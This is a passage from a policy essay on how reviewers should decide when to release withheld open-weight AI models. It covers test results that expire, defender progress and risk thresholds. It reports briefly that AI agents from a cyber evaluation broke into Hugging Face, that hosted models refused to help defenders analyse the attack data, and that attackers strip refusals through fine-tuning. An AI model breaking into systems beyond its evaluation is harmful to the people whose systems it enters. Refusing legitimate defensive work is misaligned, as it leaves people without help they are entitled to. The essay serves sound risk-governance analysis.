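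Filtering is also likely to work better for some dangers than for others. A developer can leave out specialised virology and still sell a useful programming assistant. Leaving out the knowledge needed for hacking would be much harder, because finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as writing or repairing one.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the American technology company AE Studio worked on training models so that a sensitive capability collects in a separable module, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. Vetted users could then have the complete model while everyone else downloaded the rest. In principle, a developer could release the general model immediately and reconsider the missing module later. Before approving such a release, a reviewer would need to test how quickly an adversary could teach the published part the missing capability.

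Filtering and modular training can do little for a restricted model that already exists, because the developer would have to train a new model to add them. At a second review a year later, the weights will therefore usually be no more resistant to tampering than before, and less resistant if attackers have found better methods.

### Why test results expire

What people can do with a restricted model's fixed weights changes while the model waits for review. The clearest example is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI made by training GLM-5.2's base model further. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.AI's own figures, in which the further training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. In a separate test, the number of exploit tasks completed within a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105.

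A June review that measured GLM-5.2 as published would have missed most of this potential. A worst-case evaluation might have found some of it, but only if the testers had training methods as good as Z.AI's. The gpt-oss study, in which further training for hacking made almost no difference, might well have misled them. Wallace and colleagues blamed many of gpt-oss's failures on general problems, such as poor time management and mistakes with tools, which developers have worked hard on since.

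Better tools can raise a model's abilities without any training. A browser helped gpt-oss considerably in biology, and a search tool can restore information that a filter removed. Letting a model work longer can also help, as it did for GPT-5.3 Codex. Someone who downloads a model in 2026 can connect it to whatever tools exist in 2028.

As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford expensive attacks. If the price of computing halved in the two years between reviews, a training run that cost $2 million at the first review would cost $1 million at the second. Training data may also become easier to obtain. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to create flawed laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to correct, and an attacker with a stronger model could produce better exercises.

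Comparisons with other models can go out of date even faster. SecureBio tested gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1-0528 but not against Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after it finished its analysis. The passage of time tends to favour release here, because a restricted model's marginal risk can fall even while its worst-case score rises.

Outdated test results are most serious for a model that a developer has already published, because a new technique may make the model more dangerous after the developer can no longer withhold it. A release review should therefore consider what an adversary could do with the weights over the several years people might use them, not only on the day of the test.

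### What a second review must repeat

A finding that a model is dangerous stays valid longer than a finding that it is safe. If testers have shown that a modified model can build working exploits, it will still be able to do so next year, even if the flaws it was tested on have been fixed. If they failed to make it dangerous, someone with better methods might succeed. Later reviewers can therefore accept earlier proof of a capability, but they have to test again for any capability the first reviewers didn't find.

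It makes sense to start by comparing the restricted model with current open models, because this takes relatively few resources and the result is the most likely to have changed. The reviewer should modify the strongest open model in the same way as the restricted one, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. If the two modified models are equally capable at the dangerous task and run on similar hardware, release adds little risk. If not, the reviewer needs to know how dangerous the restricted model could now become.

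To answer that, the testers have to repeat the further training with current methods, data and tools, and with a budget adjusted for the new price of computing. This is the most expensive part of the review. They should also rerun the original procedure with current tools. If the score rises, they will know the tools are responsible, and can expect it to rise again as tools improve.

Reviewers should assume that an adversary can remove ordinary refusals, so there is little point in measuring them again. A developer that claims its model resists tampering should have to show that it withstands the latest attacks, including simple ones without fine-tuning and combined ones that add a search tool. People other than the developer should choose these attacks, because several defences have failed against methods that their inventors did not try.

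The reviewer also needs some new test questions. Models trained since the first review may have seen the old ones, which would make the open alternatives look more capable than they are and the release look safer. The restricted model's weights have stayed the same, so keeping some of the old questions would still help show how much its results had changed.

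## Judging whether defences have caught up

Retesting a restricted model can show how dangerous it has become, but not how well people can protect themselves from it. Reviewers therefore also need evidence of which protections defenders have adopted while the developer withheld the weights.

### Three ways to limit harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and that use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Withholding weights slows the spread. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

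"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. In one example, a criminal uses a language model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secret files. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. To remedy a theft, it can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand to mislead whoever buys the files.

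People making a release decision can easily overlook remedies, which can limit the harm even from attacks that nobody foresaw. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients whichever flaw an attacker used to shut down the grid. The US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions had to improvise in November 2026, after intruders got into some of its systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026), it gave banks that file in bulk until 30 December to submit reports due from 18 November onward, and pointed them to a hotline for urgent cases. Both steps were ways to keep the reports coming despite the intrusion.

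Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting, which means identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it works. They recommend staged release because it gives people more time to do this. But they point out that society took decades to act against smoking after most people understood the danger. Their avoidance, defence and remedy measures are only illustrations, and they don't assess how well any of them works, so a reviewer would have to find that out separately.

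### From a discovered flaw to an installed repair

Progress is easiest to follow in cybersecurity, because each flaw leaves a trail of dates between its discovery and the installation of a repair.

Three flaws in Bitcoin Core, software that many computers on the Bitcoin network run, show how much the time between a report and a released fix can vary. The Block's *Bitcoin Core discloses three patched security flaws, including high-severity mining bug* (2026) reports that a researcher told the project about the most serious one on 26 September 2025 and a fix was released 14 days later. Another researcher had reported a less serious flaw in April. Programmers finished that fix in June, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Bitcoin Core security flaws*, but the project did not release it in a new version until October.

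The project waited another 13 months before describing the flaws publicly. It normally keeps the details private until the affected versions are out of date, which gives users time to upgrade. The secrecy is only partial because anyone can study changes to open-source code, and a strong AI model may make it easier to work out what a change was meant to fix.

A reviewer has to decide which of these dates marks the end of the defenders' work. In Commey's window formula, with the baseline rate for adversaries and no time limit, defenders who take 14 days on average finish before adversaries 96% of the time. If they average 410 days, the time from the report of the most serious Bitcoin flaw to its public description, they finish first 48% of the time.

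| What happened | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Report to shipped fix | Bitcoin Core, most serious flaw | 14 days |
| Report to shipped fix | Bitcoin Core, less serious flaw | About 6 months |
| Shipped fix to public description | Bitcoin Core | 13 months |
| Report to protection in the browser | Chrome, compromised website keys | Within 2 hours |
| Official listing to federal deadline | Ivanti, two flaws | 3 days and 14 days |

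A fix can spread quickly when one company controls the updates, as with web browsers. In October 2026, a researcher proved that anyone could work out several secret keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. With such a key, an attacker can impersonate any site to software that trusts the company. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Chrome blocked the keys within two hours and Mozilla in under three, but other software that relies on eMudhra is likely to remain a problem for much longer.

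AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws so much that administrators are now under strain to install the patches. According to Hackaday, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October updates and nearly 1,000 in September. The September figure was already about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft credits language models for the increase. A company of its size can evidently write patches at that rate, but its customers' administrators still have to test and install them.

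Administrators can start by patching the flaws that attackers are known to use. By October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of such flaws, in a year when Microsoft had passed 4,000 in total. But the list can include only flaws that someone has noticed being used, and a newly published model might let attackers use many others that previously took too much work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the list, also sets deadlines for repairs. On Friday 30 October it added two flaws that attackers had already exploited in Ivanti Connect Secure, which employees use to reach a company's network from outside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that civilian federal agencies had until the following Monday to deal with one and until 13 November for the other. Earlier that week, *CISA gives federal agencies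 until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline two days away for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

Those deadlines reflect what the government thinks agencies can do in an emergency, not what the agencies achieved, and they don't bind private companies. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The security firm Rapid7 advised Ivanti's customers to search for signs of a break-in after patching, because the attackers had evaded Ivanti's checking tool.

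Attackers can move faster than any of these deadlines. Freedom Bunker describes an FBI notice of 13 November about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some attacks went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. The engineer withdrew the tool in October, but it kept spreading. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* lists intrusions at several US agencies within days of one another in November. These intrusions suggest that even well-funded defenders were struggling, but they don't show whether open-weight models were involved.

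### What early access has delivered

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. As Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

That is an impressive result for discovery, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. If maintainers fix only a small share of what the model finds, the programme will mainly have produced a long list of weaknesses that somebody might steal. OpenAI plans to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and relax the model's cyber safeguards through a similar programme, Daybreak. For both programmes, the useful figures would be how many flaws maintainers confirmed, how many patches they shipped, and how many vulnerable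 systems now run the patched versions.

Closer to the end of the chain, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, says its Lightwell project has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. The project has $5 billion in funding and 20,000 engineers. Staff check each report, write a patch for the exact version a customer is running, agree the patch with the library's maintainers, and send the customer a signed copy.

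Customers still have to install the fixes, so 400 fixes does not mean 400 flaws removed from every system. Lightwell's manager said that finding bugs was "only half the battle", and that the real work was adapting fixes to programs already in use. The early adopters are mostly large banks and payment companies. A small hospital that runs the same libraries may benefit from a fix if the maintainers adopt it, but the hospital won't have Red Hat's engineers to help install it.

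The US government is trying to coordinate this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under a June 2026 executive order. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, many found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps decide which to repair first. When Gold Eagle launched in July, the White House (2026) announced that this process had begun but did not say how many flaws had been received or repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive still described the public information as limited.

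Gold Eagle may be weakest at getting flaws fixed, which is where help is most needed. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate that does not require companies to fix anything. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed what was still undecided on 29 July, including whether software developers would commit to writing patches, whether infrastructure owners would commit to installing them, and how the programme would get patches to equipment already in the field. Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations handle reports of flaws, compared a clearinghouse without the internal capacity to process those reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

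Luta has a commercial interest in that criticism, but the Microsoft figures support it. There are now plenty of reports but too few people to test and install patches. A reviewer should therefore give a clearinghouse little weight until it can show how many repairs have reached the systems at risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of an open-weight model helping defenders in an emergency came in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. During the response, hosted models refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 that it ran itself.

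The refusals probably happened because records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and exploit code, so a request to explain them can look much like a request for help with an attack. A filter that blocks attackers may also block the people investigating an attack, who have little time to argue with a provider.

The incident shows that hosted access can fail a legitimate defender during an attack, and that an open model can serve instead. Tse and colleagues list this as a benefit of open weights, since defenders can run a model on their own equipment during an incident and depend less on a few closed providers. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2's weights less than a month before the attack. If it had delayed the release by two months, Hugging Face would have needed another open model or a provider willing to lift its filters.

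Other options might also have worked, such as an older open model. A provider could approve security teams in advance and give them a version that accepts attack data, which would avoid refusals without publishing the weights. That arrangement would not help defenders who cannot share the data with an outside company or who had never thought to apply.

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it is an AI company whose staff know how to run large models. A water utility in the same position might not have had the hardware, or anyone who could set the model up that day. And we can't tell from the incident how many attackers were using GLM-5.2 at the time, so we can't conclude from it that publishing the model did more good than harm.

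The incident is even weaker evidence on whether a developer should release a more capable restricted model, because GLM-5.2, which did the work, was already public. Anyone citing the incident to argue for releasing a stronger model would have to identify defensive work that existing open models cannot do and that defenders cannot get done through vetted access.

### Why biology is slower

Biological defences can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch, which a company can send to millions of computers overnight. They depend on laboratories, factories and clinics, and many of them have to be ready before an attack.

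Screening DNA orders is an example of avoidance. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory screening as one way to make a society more resilient. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check properly. If suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders, a determined attacker can go to the other 10%, or look for a machine to make the DNA themselves.

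The next defence is detection, for instance by testing patients or wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Detection cannot prevent the release of a pathogen, but it allows the response to start while fewer people are infected. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means one sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins.

Vaccines are the slowest defence to put in place. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that sufficiently capable models might make it possible to weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

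The COVID-19 record supports his claim about distribution more than his claim about design. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. Vaccinating much of the world took considerably longer. Earlier work on related viruses had given researchers a head start, which they might not have against an engineered virus.

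Amodei says the open letter he was answering claims that broad access to AI capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Bernardi and colleagues give one reason this might be true in biology. Removing a model's knowledge of virology to stop terrorists may also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. The trial in which language models gave laboratory novices no clear advantage is also weak evidence against a quick attack.

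Neither point removes the delay that worries Amodei. Even if an open model could design a good vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. An attacker would face practical obstacles too, but would not need to protect a whole population. On this point Amodei's argument is stronger than the reply, at least for a model that gives real help with a pandemic pathogen.

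He wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, but these tests aren't enough. They can estimate what an attacker would gain from a model, but they can't measure how fast a country could make vaccines or whether its DNA suppliers check their orders, so somebody has to test those defences directly.

Slow progress on defences does not always justify a long restriction, particularly if nobody is paying for better detection or vaccine factories. Some measures, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, work against many airborne diseases, so governments can start on them without knowing which pathogen a future model might help someone make.

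### Whether the encryption warnings matter here

Upgrading encryption may be another defence that takes years to build. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four mathematical papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On 3 December, ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had issued a joint statement supporting a government call to upgrade encryption.

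The announcements have little direct bearing on when to release a model's weights. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the result poses no immediate threat to existing encryption, and that the other three papers support the security of this family of methods. The attack needs a large quantum computer that does not yet exist. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the attack beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

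Some repairs can take years. Before the papers appeared, the US government had already ordered its agencies to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, and the US military had set itself deadlines in 2030 and 2031. An attacker can also copy encrypted data today and wait for a machine that can decrypt it, so a later upgrade won't protect that data. If a future model found a practical attack, a restriction of a few months would be far too short for everyone to replace the affected systems.

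Anthropic also gave drafts of its results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, so defenders could examine the discovery without access to the model that made it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the reviewers recommended continuing to move to the new standards while combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one broken method would not expose everything. For some dangers, sharing findings early may give defenders most of the benefit of early access to the model.

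### Milestones for each kind of danger

Defences against different dangers take different amounts of time, so a single waiting period would suit few of them. Twelve months is ample for a browser update, may be too short for repairs to old industrial equipment, and is probably not enough to make and distribute a new vaccine. But a developer who publishes a model's weights releases its hacking skills and its biological knowledge together. If the model would add serious risk in two areas, the release has to wait until the slower defence is ready.

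The reviewer should first ask which dangers the release would make worse. If a model is excellent at hacking but no better at biology than existing open models, its release should not have to wait for vaccine factories to be built. For the dangers the release would make worse, the reviewer can look at what defenders have achieved instead of how many months have passed.

The milestones below illustrate how this could work. They are not taken from any existing rule, and the numbers are starting points for discussion, not proven levels of safety.

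| Danger | Illustrative milestone | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Maintainers have fixed 90% of the serious flaws the restricted model found in an agreed set of programs | Compare the list of flaws with shipped patches |
| Hacking | 80% of exposed systems run the fixed versions | Survey systems connected to the internet |
| Hacking | Hospitals and utilities can restore essential services within a day | Hold unannounced drills |
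| Biology | Every major DNA supplier catches a suspicious order | Place harmless test orders |
| Biology | Health agencies notice a simulated outbreak within two weeks | Run an exercise with invented cases |
| Biology | Manufacturers can produce a large batch of a new vaccine within 100 days of receiving a sequence | Rehearse with a harmless target |
| Encryption | Agencies can replace a broken method on their most sensitive systems within 30 days | Switch methods in a drill |

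For hacking, testers can check defences more directly by using the restricted model itself. Suppose it finds 50 serious flaws in the agreed programs in January, using a fixed amount of computing power. Maintainers repair them, and in July the testers run the model again with the same amount. If it finds only ten new flaws, defenders have probably removed most of what it can easily find. If it finds another 50, the repairs have not made the programs much harder to attack, and six more months of the same work may not help.

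The testers would have to use the versions of programs that people actually run, because a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. They should also repeat the test with a larger budget and a modified version of the model. Someone other than the developer should choose the programs, because a developer that wants to release the model could pick software whose maintainers are unusually quick to fix flaws.

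A missed milestone is not always a good reason to keep waiting. If the share of repaired systems rose from 40% to 70% in six months, more time would probably help. If it stayed at 40%, the reviewer should find out why before extending the restriction. Hospitals may lack staff to install the patches, or a manufacturer may have stopped supporting the equipment. In that case, funding staff or replacements would protect more people than withholding the weights for another six months.

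## Setting risk thresholds and changing them over time

A reviewer who knows how much defences have improved still has to decide whether they have improved enough. This requires a risk threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk at which the permitted form of release changes. Raising the threshold allows developers to release models that are more dangerous.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining the point at which severe risks become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That commitment has produced little for open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies consider withholding frontier weights one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure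 for deciding when to withhold them.

### What a threshold can measure

Most proposals use one of four measures, or a mixture of them.

| Threshold | What it measures | How a developer could game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Train a small model on a stronger model's answers | Models below the line become more capable |
| Tested capability | Performance on dangerous tasks | Test with weak tools or little effort | New tools raise the score of an unchanged model |
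| Marginal risk | Risk added to what people can already do | Pick a convenient model for comparison | Falls as rivals publish, even if total risk grows |
| Estimated harm | Likelihood and severity of damage | Choose favourable assumptions | Changes with attackers, tools and defences |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it. Raman and colleagues describe compute as the usual first test of which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

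A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations soon stops corresponding to the same level of ability. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, two years later, far below a threshold of 10^25. If an accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the cost of training that model would fall from about $21 million to $2.3 million, even if computing got no cheaper.

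To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would therefore have to lower the threshold. But as computing gets cheaper, more developers will train models with over 10^25 operations, and many of those models will be far from the frontier. A regulator that wanted to oversee only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold. For decisions about open weights, the argument for lowering it is stronger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models appear.

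Compute is also a poor measure for reviewing a restricted model, because the size of its training run never changes. Every review would reach the same answer until someone moved the threshold. The size of the original run also doesn't show what later training could add, as Z.AI demonstrated when it made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

### Thresholds based on tests

Capability thresholds are a more direct measure of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for a few areas of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical cyber model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

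OpenAI's Critical threshold is a description, not a score, so someone has to judge when a model meets it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra was Critical.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a model meets even a numerical threshold. Suppose the threshold allows a model to raise a novice's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and a trial finds an increase of 7 points with a margin of error of 5. A reviewer who uses the average would pass the model, but one who uses the upper end of the range, 12 points, would fail it. Raman and colleagues mention both approaches and recommend a larger trial when the range overlaps the threshold.

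How people use a model can also take it over a threshold. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of software flaws. A model that stayed well below a threshold when tested alone might exceed it as part of such a team, even with the same weights.

Raman and colleagues want a margin of safety, particularly for open weights. They suggest setting the limit about halfway to a human expert's level. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards because they are so easy to remove.

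OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how strict the halfway rule would be. On the test of written answers about biological threats, the limit would have been about 10%, and the modified gpt-oss would have exceeded it because it beat even the full expert baseline. However, existing open models did about as well on that test, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit access to this capability. One test is not enough to decide a release, but a capability threshold and a marginal-risk threshold can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

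OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) suggests a more general measure. Developers would base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would let those limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal is about developing superintelligence, but a regulator could also use perplexity when deciding whether weights may be released.

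Perplexity would take little compute to calculate, but it has serious weaknesses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Anyone could run the calculation once the weights were released, though a developer might improve the result by training on the test text. A good score would not show whether a model can exploit a browser or help a novice grow a virus.

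### Thresholds based on comparison and harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. That consensus doesn't settle what to compare a model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

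They think assessing marginal risk is generally sensible but are wary of using competitors as the baseline. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival must show that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not add much to the total risk. All three are hard to show. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold when it launched the model with stricter protections in May 2025, and a company knows less about a competitor's model than about its own. The first two points are easier to settle when the rival's weights are public, because anyone with the hardware can download, modify and test the model.

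It is hard to judge how much releasing a dangerous model adds to total risk, even when another is already available. Williams and colleagues explain that a second model adds nothing to misuse only if attackers already know about the first, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. An attacker might benefit from both by using one to plan an intrusion and the other to write the code. Accidents also become more common as more people use unsafe models, regardless of which company released one first.

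A threshold based on estimated harm would limit the chance of damage directly. For example, a regulator might let a release add no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 100 people. Raman and colleagues report that Koessler and others favour this general type of threshold. Of the four measures, only estimated harm falls directly when vaccines improve or repairs get faster.

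The estimate is hard to produce. Suppose experts think that between one and ten groups a year would attempt an attack, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then between 0.001 and 0.5 a year, a 500-fold range. A developer could choose figures near the bottom of these ranges, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. The developer could also leave out whole types of attack, which is why Koessler and others want stricter limits when an assessment covers fewer scenarios.

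European regulators expect developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to a measure quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

These measures work best at different stages of a decision. Compute can show which models need testing, and capability tests can show whether a model is dangerous. Marginal risk and estimated harm are more useful for the release decision itself, because they account for substitutes and defences.

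### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to combine these considerations for open weights. They start from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which defines red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings that call for stronger safety measures). They then use four considerations to assess how much extra caution open weights require.

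The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the rules and oversight there. The developer of a hosted model can enforce the same conditions on everyone, but someone who downloads the weights can put the model in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including criminals, accidents and faults in the model. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Most importantly, these groups can help one another, since ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has modified.

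The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, Tse and colleagues would measure it with a worst-case evaluation. They focus especially on bottleneck capabilities, the skills without which an attack would fail.

Together, these three considerations determine how exposed society is, and the fourth, societal resilience, determines how much exposure it can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds that amount, so the same model might be unacceptable in January and acceptable in October if defenders have repaired enough systems in between. Open weights can themselves strengthen resilience if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the same models.

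Tse and colleagues set lower capability limits for open weights than for hosted models. A host's controls prevent some of the harm that a dangerous capability would otherwise cause, but publishing the weights removes those controls and gives all four groups the model at once. They allow the limits to rise later if outside users become good at finding threats and sharing defences.

Each model falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model for harm, so the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer may release the model in stages, give vetted researchers access, or offer an API while it considers publishing the weights. In the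 red zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, outside defences are the only protection left.

Tse and colleagues recommend a single overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, and the framework has no formula for comparing exposure with resilience. That is probably realistic, but it means two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. If the reviewer is also the developer, as Z.AI is for its own models, outsiders need to see the reasoning.

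It is also unclear whose resilience should count. Weights published in one country are available in others within hours, and a well-prepared country may be able to withstand a model that would badly hurt a poorly prepared one. A limit based on the least prepared country might block nearly every strong model, but one based on the developer's own country would leave others with risks they never accepted.

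Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models. Open models that surpass the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, those that equal it would get standard tests, and those well below it would get lighter checks. But a model that trails the closed frontier and is far ahead of every other open model might then get only a light check, although it would be the most dangerous model that anyone could run without supervision. The best existing open model is a better comparison, because attackers can already run it without supervision.

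Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after an important change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. They should also check periodically whether general growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with a model becoming more widely available as evidence of its safety accumulates. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as researchers apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some models would not be released at all.

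These tiers are more specific than the yellow zone about who gets what, but Özcan and colleagues leave government safety institutes to work out the thresholds between the tiers. They expect the tiers to change mainly as technical safeguards improve, for example if developers find reliable ways to trace copies. Tse and colleagues would also consider whether hospitals and software maintainers had become better prepared.

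Verified downloads are riskier than a sandbox because every recipient holds a copy of the weights. If 200 research groups have copies and each has a 0.2% chance per year of leaking them, there is about a 33% chance of at least one leak in the first year. A leak would turn the tier into a public release that nobody approved. A sandbox avoids this, although some research needs more freedom than it allows.

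*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with a closed or structured release, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period and they are confident in managing the risks. However, the absence of substantial harm under hosted access is limited evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because the filters and account checks may have prevented harm.

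### Thresholds that move by rule

The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold to keep it from going out of date. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. The Commission is supposed to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

The Commission has other grounds for treating a model as a systemic risk. Raman and colleagues list the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, the number of registered users, and whether the model reaches at least 10,000 business users. These criteria help identify small but capable models that a compute threshold would miss. Counting users works less well for open weights, since someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't register with the developer. Crossing the EU's threshold brings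 extra duties but doesn't prohibit publication.

The US government built automatic adjustment into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of closed models' weights. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption would grow whenever someone published a stronger open model, without a new decision by officials. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, so nobody knows how well the automatic adjustment would have worked.

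Tying the threshold to what open models can already do suits a review of restricted models, because officials would not have to keep restricting a capability that anyone could download. But a single reckless release would loosen the threshold for every developer. The rule would also need a separate comparison for each dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was close to the closed frontier on a general index but well behind it on cyber tests. If regulators had used the general index, Kimi K3's release could have allowed the release of closed models whose hacking skills had no open equivalent.

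Several companies have given themselves similar flexibility. The clauses Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 mostly concern safeguards, but they show how a rival's behaviour can change a company's limits.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition offers little protection if both developers publish their weights, because users can remove the safeguards from either model.

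Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company lower its requirements if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed lower requirements only in an "extreme emergency", so the exception became much broader in less than two years.

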